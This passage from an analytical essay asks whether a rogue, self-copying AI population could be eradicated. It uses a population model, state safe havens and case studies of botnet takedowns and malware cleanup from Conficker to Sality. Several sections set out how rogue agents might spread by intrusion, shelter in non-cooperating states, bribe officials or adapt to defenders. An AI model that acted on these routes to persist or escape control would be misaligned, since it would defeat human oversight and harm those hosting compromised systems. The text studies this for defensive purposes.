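The one-copy argument depends on a remnant growing at the same rate whatever its size. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, examine what happens when agents are more capable in larger groups. In their model, agents break into computers to add more agents. In each period the population loses a fraction μ of its members, and a successful break-in adds κ new agents for every existing one that took part. If agents work alone and each succeeds with probability *q*, the population grows whenever κ*q* is greater than μ, regardless of its size. One capable survivor is then enough to regrow the population, as Segerie feared.

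If the agents work together, the probability of success rises with their number, *N*, and becomes

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^−β

Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of known size *N*₀, and β measures how much teamwork helps. The population now has a critical size, at which κ*p*(*N*) equals μ. It grows above that size, and below it shrinks even if nobody makes any further effort. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, and have found it in animals that depend on each other to survive. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, a group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs 20 per cent to break even. With β at 0.035, the critical size is about 463.

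If real agents behaved like this, splitting into cells would hurt them. Cells of 50 that never contacted each other would each be too small to sustain themselves, and if cells did co-operate, defenders could trace the contacts between them. A moderate increase in effort could also turn growth into decline. With the same starting numbers, raising the share of agents lost per period by a quarter lifts the critical size from 463 to about 2,900, so a haven with 1,000 copies that had been growing would begin to shrink.

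In the model, however, more capable agents have a lower critical size, and agents good enough to break even alone have none. The sensitivity that helps defenders in this example also means that a small improvement in the agents could undo the defenders' work. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory, and they do not know where the threshold lies for any real system, or whether there is one.

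### How safe havens are

Russia is the usual example of a haven. Its constitution bars the extradition of Russian citizens, so foreign police generally have to wait for a suspect to travel. Some suspects do, including Aleksei Volkov of St Petersburg, who had helped ransomware gangs break into American companies. Police in Rome arrested him, and a US court sentenced him to 81 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) shows that such cases continue. Cyprus detained one of those three in May 2025, and he first appeared in a San Francisco court more than a year later, according to The Moscow Times' *США экстрадировали третьего российского хакера с начала лета* (2026). But Eckel, in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, describes arrests of Russian hackers abroad as now relatively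 rare, and suggests that the man caught in Thailand had been careless.

The most dependable way to catch criminals who live in a haven is to arrest them when they travel to a country such as Thailand. An AI agent has no reason to travel, so a haven would be safer for a rogue AI than for a criminal. However, a haven for people does not always protect their equipment. *Russian suspect in bank account takeovers is extradited to US* (Warminsky, 2026) reports that in December 2025 US authorities seized a scheme's web domain containing thousands of stolen logins, about nine months before they announced a suspect's extradition from Georgia. A criminal can start again after losing a domain, but a rogue AI that loses its servers loses the copies running on them.

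Russia has also occasionally acted against its own hackers. In January 2022 its security service, the FSB, arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil. *Four REvil Hackers Freed After Time Served in Russian Custody* (Stahie, 2025) reports that the arrests followed pressure from US authorities. The prosecutions continued after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison* reports that a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in October 2024.

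Four others pleaded guilty to payment-card fraud and distributing malware, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Four REvil ransomware gang members released in Russia after time served*. In June 2025 a court sentenced them to five years but released them because it counted their time in custody since their arrest. Their victims were mainly American, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

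More than three years in detention is a real punishment, so the haven's protection was not absolute. But Moscow decided on the arrests, charges and sentences. In the model's terms, the removal rate in this haven rose above zero for a while, and American effort could affect it only by influencing the Russian government. That supports the structural side's claim that money and staff do not secure access. It also counts against treating havens as fixed, because diplomatic pressure is itself a kind of effort and seems to have worked once here.

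Other cases suggest that the protection is deliberate. Russia imprisoned a security officer for taking bribes from cybercriminals. Messieh (2024), in *Take the bribe but watch your back*, interprets this as a sign of how much the Kremlin wants to preserve its own protection racket, rather than as a crackdown. On that reading, hackers in Russia are safe as long as they suit the people in charge.

Hosting companies that ignore complaints, often called "bulletproof" hosts, are a weaker kind of haven. They keep a customer's server running after victims and researchers have reported it. But they need other networks to connect them to the internet and a way to take payments, and a government may be able to reach those suppliers even if it cannot reach the host. A bulletproof host whose staff, machines and suppliers are all inside a haven country is harder to deal with, mostly because of the country.

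Getting many organisations to act together is also difficult. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once a self-copying population is loose across open networks, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. That is true now, but governments that were frightened enough could create such an authority among themselves, so this obstacle is partly one of priority. They could not, however, impose it on a country that refused to join.

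### Would a state shelter a rogue AI?

The case for havens depends on a government treating rogue agents as Russia has treated its hackers. Russia has reason to tolerate them, since they bring in money and mostly harm foreigners, and the police know where to find them if they cause trouble at home. A rogue AI population might also bring in money and harm foreigners, but the state would have nobody to threaten. It could seize the servers it knew about, but it would have no assurance that the agents would keep sparing its citizens as they changed or multiplied. A government that recognised a dangerous population on its territory would therefore have much the same reason as any other government to want it gone.

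A government could decide, however, that a few hundred seemingly harmless agents paying their bills were not worth a search, particularly if a rival requested it. It could suspect that the warning was a pretext for inspecting its data centres, or want the agents for its own research. Some governments would be willing to help but lack the skill. The officer in Messieh's case took bribes, and an agent with an income could pay them too. A copy might therefore find shelter that no government had approved.

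A few unhelpful countries might not be enough to prevent the removal of a rogue AI population. Barnett, writing about states that refuse to let others track their AI hardware, thinks a small number might be manageable through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. Governments would be unlikely to make such threats over a nuisance, but they might over something that frightened them. The haven premise is therefore more convincing for a small, quiet population than for one that would draw an all-out effort.

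Even a government that co-operated would struggle to prove it. Developers save many versions of a model during training and spread copies of its parameters over many chips, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion of those parameters an unsolved problem. Even if the only remaining copy were a file in a military archive, other governments could not be sure there were no others, and whoever held the file could start a new population.

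## What happened when botnets did become a priority

If botnets survive mainly because few people try hard to remove them, those that people made an unusual effort to remove should have fared much worse than the rest. Six operations between 2009 and 2026 offer a test. They ranged from volunteers blocking domain names to hacking by the US military.

### Conficker and the volunteers of 2009

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier. One security company estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, and millions of people with counterfeit copies of Windows could not get it. *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) repeats estimates that the worm infected 15 million computers at its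 peak.

Early versions of Conficker generated 250 new domain names a day for contacting the operator. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group. Its members registered or blocked each day's names before the operator could use them. Microsoft also offered a $250,000 reward, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*.

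The fullest account of what followed is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. In February 2009 the operator released a new version and, despite the blocking, installed it on nearly a million of the infected computers. From 1 April this version would generate 50,000 domain names a day, using country-code domains. The coalition had less than three weeks to get more than 100 countries to co-operate.

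The change probably took the operator little work, but it gave the defenders 200 times as many names to block. If they had blocked 99.9 per cent of the names, they would have missed one every four days under the old system and 50 a day under the new one.

The coalition did block most of the domain names. Nearly all of the 15 members whom The Rendon Group interviewed thought they had kept the operator from controlling the botnet. But they were judging their own work, and ICANN's chronology gives reason to doubt this. Machines infected with the new version could also pass updates directly to each other, and in April another version became active on computers that already had the worm. That version deleted itself in May but left the peer-to-peer network in place. The coalition probably limited what the operator could do without shutting the operator out.

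Nobody established why Conficker's operator did so little with millions of infected machines. The blocking may have prevented the operator from carrying out a plan, or the publicity may have made using the botnet too dangerous. If the operator lost interest, the botnet's limited use is poor evidence that blocking works.

The coalition's members thought their biggest failure was leaving so many computers infected. Millions still carried the early versions in mid-2010, and some members doubted that cleaning all of them had ever been realistic.

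The Rendon Group thought the effort was probably the largest that private companies and individuals had ever mounted together in cybersecurity without an official sponsor. Yet it recommended hiring two or three people to manage the volunteers, and creating an official way to warn the US government, because the coalition had relied on personal contacts. This gives some support to the view that botnets survive because removing them is a low priority, since even the most celebrated campaign against one had no staff of its own.

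### TrickBot and Emotet

TrickBot began in 2016 as malware for stealing bank logins and later gave ransomware gangs a way into company networks. Before the November 2020 US presidential election, officials feared that criminals would use it to lock election offices' computers. That autumn, someone sent the infected machines false settings that cut them off from their command servers. Press reports attributed the operation to US Cyber Command, the military's hacking branch.

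Microsoft attacked the servers of TrickBot, malware that it estimated had infected more than a million devices since 2016. A federal court in Virginia gave the company permission to disable the servers in the United States, partly on the grounds that TrickBot infringed its copyright. Microsoft identified 69 core servers and disabled 62 of them. The operators then tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one. By its own count, it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers, or 94 per cent, by 18 October.

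That is a high rate, but within days the operators had tried to add nearly as many servers as they started with. Defenders would have had to keep up the same pace for as long as the operators kept buying servers. TrickBot survived and was spreading widely again in 2021. The gang retired it in early 2022, apparently because they preferred newer malware. Even so, TrickBot was among the targets of a European police operation in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

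The operation may have done enough if its aim was to protect the election. Voting passed without widespread trouble from ransomware, though nobody can say whether the gang had planned any. TrickBot's recovery is evidence against the view that botnets survive because removing them is a low priority, since military hackers and one of the world's largest software companies had attacked it at the same time. But it is limited evidence, because the public part of the campaign lasted only a few weeks, and a government that wanted TrickBot gone for good would presumably have continued after election day.

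Emotet spread by stealing a victim's messages and contacts and sending infected emails in the victim's name, sometimes as replies to real conversations. It had infected 1.6 million systems by January 2021, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. That month, police from eight countries took over its servers, so infected machines began connecting to police-controlled servers. Dutch officers found a database of stolen email addresses and passwords, and the authorities sent information about victims to response teams around the world, according to Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together. In April the police used the captured servers to delete the malware from victims' computers.

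The takedown left Emotet's operators with no control of the botnet, which Microsoft never achieved with TrickBot. Emotet returned about ten months later, in November 2021. Researchers saw TrickBot installing a new version of it on computers that TrickBot already controlled.

The operators could rebuild without recovering any of the 1.6 million machines they had lost. They still had their code, and enough of the operators were still free. They could also get new victims through TrickBot, another botnet, which had survived the 2020 campaign against it. Removing one botnet may achieve little if its operators can use others to rebuild.

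### The routers of Volt Typhoon

Criminals might abandon a botnet that stops making money, but Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that works for the Chinese state, has other reasons to continue. US officials accuse it of breaking into American water, energy and transport systems so that China could disrupt them in a crisis. The group used a botnet called KV, made up of hijacked routers in homes and small offices, to disguise where its traffic came from. KV became a matter of national security as soon as officials understood its purpose.

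In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, sent commands to hundreds of infected routers in the United States. The commands deleted the malware and blocked the routers from rejoining the botnet. The Department of Justice announced the operation at the end of January 2024. Most were Cisco and Netgear routers so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. If an owner restarted a router, the block disappeared and Volt Typhoon could infect it again.

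The group immediately tried to reinfect routers. Lumen, a US telecoms company, saw the attempt that same December and blocked traffic to the servers involved. Early in 2024, Lumen judged that the main part of the botnet was no longer working. But in November 2024, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding it from the same kinds of outdated router.

KV shows that a threat can be a high priority and still get a limited response. Officials regarded the threat as extremely serious, but the operation covered a few hundred devices in one country and did not replace any of them. A government could have bought every affected American owner a new router for less than the price of a fighter jet. Nobody tried this, and it might not have helped much, since Volt Typhoon could have hijacked other devices.

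### Operation Endgame

The takedowns of TrickBot, Emotet and KV were short operations, but Operation Endgame has continued since May 2024. In this campaign, Europol, the EU's police agency, and a changing group of national police forces have repeatedly attacked the suppliers of ransomware gangs. It has more than 30 public and private partners, and Europol calls it the largest international effort of its kind, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026).

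The first round of Operation Endgame targeted six malware families, including TrickBot. Police arrested four people, took down more than 100 servers in ten countries and gained control of more than 2,000 domains, according to Security MEA's *Europol Launches Largest Ever Operation Against Botnets*. One of the main suspects had earned at least €69 million by renting out criminal infrastructure, Fortune reported.

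A year later the targets included Qakbot and Danabot, two long-running botnets. Authorities issued international arrest warrants for 20 suspects, but most of them lived in Russia (O'Carroll and Connolly, 2025, *Global effort dismantles Russian-led crime group*).

In November 2025 police took down or disrupted more than 1,025 servers behind three other malware services and arrested one suspect in Athens, according to National Technology News' *Europol leads global strike on cybercrime networks*. Eurojust linked those servers to hundreds of thousands of infected computers.

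The November 2026 round involved nine countries, and authorities seized 235 servers and 257 domains. One target was Gootloader, malware that criminals spread through fake legal documents on hacked websites. It had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and contributed to ransomware attacks on 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). With a court's permission, US authorities removed it from more than 100 servers.

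These numbers measure what the police did and are a poor guide to what the criminals lost, because servers are cheap to replace. The other two targets of that round are better evidence. Police had already seized servers belonging to StealC, a password-stealing program, in June 2026, and they dismantled another 102 in November. Either the operators had rebuilt in five months or the police had missed much of the network the first time. CastleRAT, which gives criminals remote control of infected computers, became known only in 2025, after Endgame had begun. In November 2026 police seized 120 servers connected to it, more than for the other two targets combined, so new suppliers seem to have entered the market during the campaign.

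Ransomware gangs also claimed a record number of attacks in 2025, Endgame's first full calendar year. There might have been even more without Endgame, which was never meant to stop ransomware on its own. But if botnets survive because removing them is a low priority, sustained effort should make a visible difference, and so far it is hard to see a difference in the overall figures. Defenders of the low-priority view could answer that a few days of raids every several months is still a modest effort against an industry in which one supplier can earn €69 million.

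### Sality

Sality infected computers for 23 years. It first appeared in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread through USB sticks and shared drives. From 2008 it was also a peer-to-peer botnet, which its operator used to install other malware. On 31 August 2026 a coalition cut the operator off from the more than 15,000 machines still in the botnet.

The coalition was fairly small. The security company CrowdStrike did the main technical work, with the FBI, the Department of Justice and a US military investigative service. Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains from which Sality downloaded malware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Europol and Eurojust helped co-ordinate, and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is helping notify victims.

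CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes the operation. Infected machines accepted any computer that answered correctly as a member of the network. CrowdStrike exploited this to replace the real members in the machines' contact lists with its own sinkholes. It could not contact most of the infected machines directly because they were behind firewalls, so it waited for them to contact a sinkhole. The company wrote that, from the operator's perspective, infected machines "simply disappear."

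#### How much of Sality was left

The botnet had been far larger. Europol estimated that it gave the operator access to as many as a million machines at its peak, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Europol also linked more than 11 million internet addresses to it, a figure that Kapko reported as a number of devices. Counting addresses overstates a botnet's size because a computer's address can change from day to day.

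*SoK*, a 2013 study of peer-to-peer botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, supports the lower estimate. Their monitoring machines recorded about a million Sality addresses in 24 hours. So the botnet had probably shrunk by more than 98 per cent by the time of the takedown. Earlier police action may have contributed, but much of the decline probably came from people replacing old computers and running antivirus software.

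This makes the takedown weaker evidence about effort, since most of the botnet had gone before the decisive operation. Still, if Sality fell from a million machines in 2012 to 15,000 in 2026, it halved roughly every 2.3 years. At that rate, it would have taken about another 30 years to fall below one machine.

#### The evidence of neglect

The best evidence that defenders neglected Sality is that a way to attack it had been public for 13 years when CrowdStrike dismantled it. Rossow and colleagues had found a flaw that let them corrupt the botnet's lists of publicly reachable machines. One of those colleagues, Tillmann Werner, already worked at CrowdStrike and was still a researcher there at the time of the takedown. CrowdStrike called every weakness in Sality's network protocol "permanent" because the operator could not fix any of them without splitting the botnet. An updated version would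 have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

Defenders had also used the same general technique in other operations. Researchers sinkholed two versions of the spam botnet Kelihos in 2011 and 2012, and CrowdStrike compares its method to those used against GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017.

In 2013, Rossow and colleagues rated two botnets, Sality and GameOver Zeus (listed as "Zeus P2P"), as highly resistant to sinkholing. GameOver Zeus was arguably the harder target in one respect, because its machines could fall back on a list of 1,000 new domain names each week and defenders needed many domain registries to co-operate. Authorities disrupted GameOver Zeus, which stole bank logins, about a year after the study appeared, while Sality lasted until 2026.

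For its last eight years, Sality mainly installed a program that replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the victim's clipboard, so that payments went to the operator. CrowdStrike traced at least $150,000 in thefts, which is less than $20,000 a year. Other malware that Sality installed may have earned more, and in February 2022 the operator used the botnet against a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the Russian attack on Kharkiv. Still, police choosing between Sality and a suspect with €69 million would readily have chosen the suspect.

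Rossow and colleagues found that ZeroAccess, a botnet that earned money by installing other criminals' malware, was relatively easy to sinkhole, yet it was one of the longest-lived botnets in their study. They concluded that technical resilience alone could not explain how long botnets lasted.

#### The evidence of difficulty

The flaw published in 2013 was not a complete takedown plan, because it could be exploited only on machines that outsiders could contact. Rossow and colleagues found no way to remove trusted entries from the other machines' lists, and they called Sality's design "extremely resilient to sinkholing". After the takedown, Werner called it "the most complex botnet takeover we have ever done", according to The Next Web's *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026). He had an interest in making the work sound hard, but few people were better placed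 to compare it with other takeovers.

Europol had also supported police work against Sality since 2017. For nine years, authorities found and took down parts of its infrastructure in different countries, but the botnet kept working. It may have survived because it was hard to remove, or because only a few officers worked on it now and then. The Sofia Globe reported that the partners held weekly calls only in the weeks before the final operation, which suggests that the earlier work was less intense.

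Neglect and difficulty may not be separate explanations here. When Rossow and colleagues isolated a publicly reachable machine in a peer-to-peer botnet, it recovered quickly because other machines still had it on their lists. Defenders therefore achieved almost nothing unless they isolated nearly the whole network. In such a botnet, the share that survives, *d* in the earlier formula, stays close to 1 as effort increases and then falls suddenly. Someone who watched nine years of partial effort fail might reasonably have concluded that Sality was impossible to remove, but defenders could still end the operator's control of it.

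On balance, the case of Sality favors the view that botnets survive because removing them is a low priority. There were real obstacles, but a coalition of ordinary size overcame them without military force, new laws or an arrest. The same people could probably have done it several years earlier if somebody had made it their main job.

#### What the takedown left behind

The coalition contained Sality but did not remove it. CrowdStrike warned that the virus and the programs it had installed remain active on victims' machines, so the clipboard program presumably still redirects some payments. The virus also copies itself without instructions, which can continue for years. WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017, is still spreading, according to MalwareTech, although a security researcher triggered a switch that stopped it from encrypting files.

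Sality's operator is still free, and authorities have named nobody. CrowdStrike believes that the group behind the botnet works from Bashkortostan, a region of Russia. The company considers the old network irrecoverable, but it was not clear whether the operator would build another, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Emotet's operators took about ten months to return, so three months is too soon to call Sality's defeat permanent.

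Sality was also an easier target for defenders because its network could not adapt. Conficker's operator changed the worm within weeks of the coalition's first success, and TrickBot's operators began replacing servers within days. CrowdStrike could study Sality's network, whose behaviour had stayed the same for two decades, and wait until everything was ready. A rogue AI population that could rewrite its own software would be much more like Conficker, while one made of many copies of an unchanging agent might be more like Sality.

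### Why six operations are not a fair sample

Authorities did not choose these botnets at random, so their success rate may be higher or lower than it would be across all botnets. Suppose there are 100 botnets, and an operation succeeds 90 per cent of the time against the 50 easy ones and 20 per cent of the time against the 50 hard ones. Defenders who attacked all of them would succeed 55 per cent of the time. Now suppose equally skilled defenders can run only 20 operations. If they choose 18 easy botnets and 2 hard ones, perhaps because they have already infiltrated the easy ones, their success rate is 83 per cent. If they choose 18 hard ones and 2 easy ones because the hard ones do the most damage, it is 27 per cent.

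The six cases include both kinds of choice. Officials went after TrickBot because of an election and KV because of its link to the Chinese state, whether or not the timing was convenient. CrowdStrike and its partners acted against Sality once they had a method that worked. If they had given up in 2025, outsiders might never have heard about the attempt, and Sality would have looked like another botnet that nobody had tried to remove.

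Earlier research has a similar problem. Ife and colleagues describe one study of highly publicised takedowns from 2009 to 2011 and another of 19 takedown initiatives between 2008 and 2014. Police forces and companies have little reason to publicise a takedown that failed on the first day. The six operations here are only some of the known ones. They don't include, for example, the action that the United States, Canada and Germany took in March 2026 against four botnets, which had compromised more than three million devices in total, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

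None of the six botnets faced anything like a wartime effort. Cyber Command's involvement with TrickBot came closest in kind, but it was brief. No government disconnected whole networks, forced owners to replace their devices or accepted serious disruption to ordinary users to remove any of the six. The operations therefore show what happens when effort rises from very low to moderate, but not when it rises from moderate to extreme, which is where the two sides disagree most about rogue AI.

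Whether a botnet recovered also depended on what its operators decided to do. A person who loses a botnet can retire, take a job or decide that prison is too likely, and a takedown followed by a retirement looks the same as a takedown that worked. Rogue agents with a persistent goal might never quit, so the same methods may work less well on them than these operations suggest. Volt Typhoon is the closest match in this respect, since its members presumably rebuild because their government wants them to.

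However, human operators also had advantages that rogue agents might lack. Emotet's operators could keep a copy of their code even while police held every server. If a rogue AI population lost every machine it ran on, nobody would be left to rebuild it unless a person decided to. The returns of Emotet and TrickBot are therefore evidence about what happens when the operators survive a takedown, and whether a rogue AI population would survive one is still in dispute.

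Even with these problems, the results do not fit the simplest version of either side's argument. Military involvement did not eliminate TrickBot, while a much quieter operation disabled Sality. The operators' options afterwards seem to have mattered at least as much as the force defenders used, though six cases are too few to establish that.

| Botnet and date | Who acted, and with what powers | Devices | What stopped working | What returned or remained |
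|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Volunteer coalition, by agreement with domain registries | Up to 15 million by some estimates | Most of the domains the operator could use for commands | New versions in February and April 2009; millions of infections in mid-2010 |
| TrickBot, autumn 2020 | US Cyber Command, according to press reports; Microsoft, with a court order | Over 1 million since 2016 | 94% of the core servers that Microsoft identified | New servers within days; widespread again in 2021 |
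| Emotet, January 2021 | Police from eight countries, by seizing servers and making arrests | 1.6 million | All of the operators' control | New version in November 2021, installed through TrickBot |
| KV (Volt Typhoon), December 2023 | FBI, with court permission to alter private routers | Hundreds in the US | The malware on those routers and their link to the botnet | Attempt to reinfect routers the same month; rebuilding reported in November 2024 |
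| Operation Endgame, May 2024 to November 2026 | Europol and national police, through seizures, arrests and court-authorised removal | Hundreds of thousands in the November 2025 round alone | Over 1,300 servers in the rounds of May 2024, November 2025 and November 2026 together | 102 more StealC servers within five months of earlier seizures; new malware such as CastleRAT |
| Sality, August 2026 | CrowdStrike, US agencies and three European countries, by sinkholing and domain seizures | Over 15,000, down from as many as 1 million | The operator's control of the network | Malware still on victims' machines; operator free |

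## Whether infected devices get cleaned when someone makes it their job

Cutting off a botnet's operator usually leaves the malware on victims' machines, as the coalition against Conficker learned. These uncleaned devices are the best measured of the structural limits that opponents of the low-priority view cite. Infected machines keep contacting a sinkhole for years, so researchers can count them and compare places where somebody took on the cleaning with places where nobody did. Michel van Eeten, who had interviewed internet providers in 2007, co-wrote both main studies, so the best evidence comes largely from one research group.

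### Conficker in 62 countries

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) estimates how quickly 62 countries got rid of the Conficker worm, using sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The worm's operators had abandoned it, so the decline in infections mostly reflected cleaning and the replacement of old computers.

A weekly count of internet addresses would have exaggerated the problem in Germany, where a home's address typically changed every day, compared with the Netherlands, where it could stay the same for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted addresses per hour and divided by the number of broadband subscribers. In most countries infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell roughly exponentially:

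*B*(*t*) = *H* × e^(−γ*t*)

Here *H* is the number of infections at the peak, *t* is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, so a typical country lost 37 per cent of its infections each year and took about 18 months to halve them. The slowest countries lost about 23 per cent a year and the fastest more than 50 per cent. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years.

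Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national anti-botnet programmes by late 2011, and Finland had run a similar system since 2005. A typical programme collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers and offered customers removal tools through a website or call centre. Asghari and colleagues found no visible difference in cleanup speed between these countries and others, although they had expected these countries to be faster. Their test gave a p-value of 0.54, which means that if the programmes had no effect, a gap at least as large would appear more than half the time.

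With so few programmes to compare, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Staff at the German programme also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the programme opened in 2010. Providers may also have ignored the data because a worm without an operator seemed harmless. Asghari and colleagues thought that would have been a mistake, because about 15 per cent of the addresses in the sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a botnet that was still dangerous, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole (6 per cent in a stricter day-by-day comparison).

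One hint that providers could make a difference comes from the Netherlands. Dutch internet providers' networks held 72 per cent of the country's infections in 2010 and 37 per cent in 2013. In the other countries with programmes, that share changed by at most seven percentage points. Infections at Dutch providers therefore fell by more than three-quarters relative to infections elsewhere in the country. Asghari and colleagues call this a minor deviation, but the two largest Dutch providers had voluntarily set up their own cleaning programmes, which might explain it.

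Otherwise, the best predictors of how badly a country was infected had little to do with botnet policy. Infections peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in countries with low rates, after allowing for their general level of computer development. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, which would have protected them. In many countries Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. Apparently, its victims were slower than average to replace their computers, and cleanup efforts weren't reaching them.

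The national programmes were therefore a weak test of what happens when cleaning becomes someone's job. They gave providers information, but Asghari and colleagues thought future programmes also needed to commit providers to acting on it. Two North American providers that contacted customers about Conficker reported that some customers repeatedly ignored the notices and others were soon reinfected.

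### What happened when a provider cut customers off

An internet provider can make an infection notice very hard to ignore. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with a European provider that had several million customers, some of whom had devices infected with Mirai. Mirai infects cameras, video recorders, routers and similar devices, often by trying factory-set passwords.

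The provider moved infected customers into a "walled garden", a restricted connection that reached only 41 websites, including online banks and sources of removal tools. Anyone who tried to visit another site saw a page about the infection and how to remove it. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done about the infection, but they lost this option if it kept coming back. After 30 days, the provider released customers who had done nothing.

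From November 2017 to April 2018, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned newly reported customers to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. They counted a customer as still infected if the connection showed any sign of Mirai in the three weeks after that. They also tracked two non-randomised groups on networks where the provider sent no Mirai notices.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
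|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Customers of the provider's cheaper brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

About three of the 40 quarantined customers remained infected, compared with 11 of the 43 who were not notified. The difference was statistically significant despite the small groups. Email had no detectable effect, and only half of the emailed customers interviewed later remembered receiving it.

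The cleaning rate was probably high among customers who heard nothing because Mirai usually disappears when a device restarts. Businesses may restart their equipment less often, which would explain their lower rate. But a restart does not fix the weakness that let Mirai in. Çetin and colleagues restarted seven vulnerable devices in the laboratory and reconnected them to the internet. All but one caught Mirai again within an hour, and the router took less than two minutes on average. If a device takes an hour to catch Mirai and its owner restarts it once a day, it will be infected about 96 per cent of the time.

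Real customers did far better than that. Of 97 people whom the provider had quarantined in an earlier phase, only five were infected again in the following five months. Some had dealt with the cause, since about 40 per cent of quarantined customers told the provider that they had disconnected a device. Others had misunderstood the problem, and about a third ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. These actions don't explain why most customers who received no notice also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and Çetin and colleagues could not find a satisfactory explanation.

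The 92 per cent applies only to infections that the provider knew about. The provider relied on daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, which on any given day covered only about a tenth of the infected connections that the researchers could see. Across the provider's consumer network, the number of infected customers fell by about half, from around 150 a day to under 80 by the end of the experiment, and causes other than quarantine may have contributed.

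Quarantine also annoys customers. About half of those quarantined called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who got an email. In the earlier phase, 18 of the 97 said they could not work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* also concludes that quarantine works but is costly. Only a fraction of providers used it, and Çetin and colleagues suggested that governments might have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks. Providers' limited use of quarantine looks much more like a result of low priority than of a structural limit, although cleaning would be harder if the malware survived a restart, as some newer kinds already did in 2018.

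### Deleting malware without the owner's help

Police can also remove malware themselves if they have a way into the infected machine and legal permission to use it. Until December 2016, Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally let judges issue search warrants only for their own district, one of 94. An amendment then let a single judge approve remote searches in other districts if a suspect had hidden a computer's location by technical means, or if an investigation concerned hacked computers in five or more districts. Almost any botnet meets the second condition. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify owners but don't need their consent.

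#### Emotet

The Emotet uninstaller of April 2021 relied mainly on European law. After the takedown that January, European police put their own file on captured servers, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine Emotet update. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

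The file also contained an instruction to uninstall Emotet on 25 April. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that Germany's federal police, the BKA, led this part of the operation. The BKA waited three months so it could collect evidence and identify the affected systems.

Published figures for the number of computers in the Emotet cleanup differ by a factor of about 20. The BKA said it had redirected more than 50,000 systems to its own servers, while SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* gives roughly one million. The BKA's figure is probably closer to the number of machines the police could still reach, because the million matches estimates of the botnet's size before the takedown. The uninstaller went to machines around the world, though WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) notes some uncertainty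 about whether it covered those in the United States.

The legal basis was improvised. Slides from the prosecutors in charge, the Generalstaatsanwaltschaft Frankfurt am Main, describe a "hybrid" court order that combined seizure powers with technical measures and covered systems police had not yet discovered. According to heise's *Botnet Plug-X*, many experts thought the BKA had at least stretched the law.

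#### PlugX

PlugX was technically about as easy to remove as malware gets, because it had a built-in command to delete itself. A Chinese state-backed group, Mustang Panda, made a version that spread through USB drives and then lost control of it. In September 2023, researchers at the French company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an abandoned internet address that infected computers were still contacting. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses connected each day, and 2.5 million from more than 170 countries connected over six months. One short reply from Sekoia's server would trigger the delete command on any infected computer.

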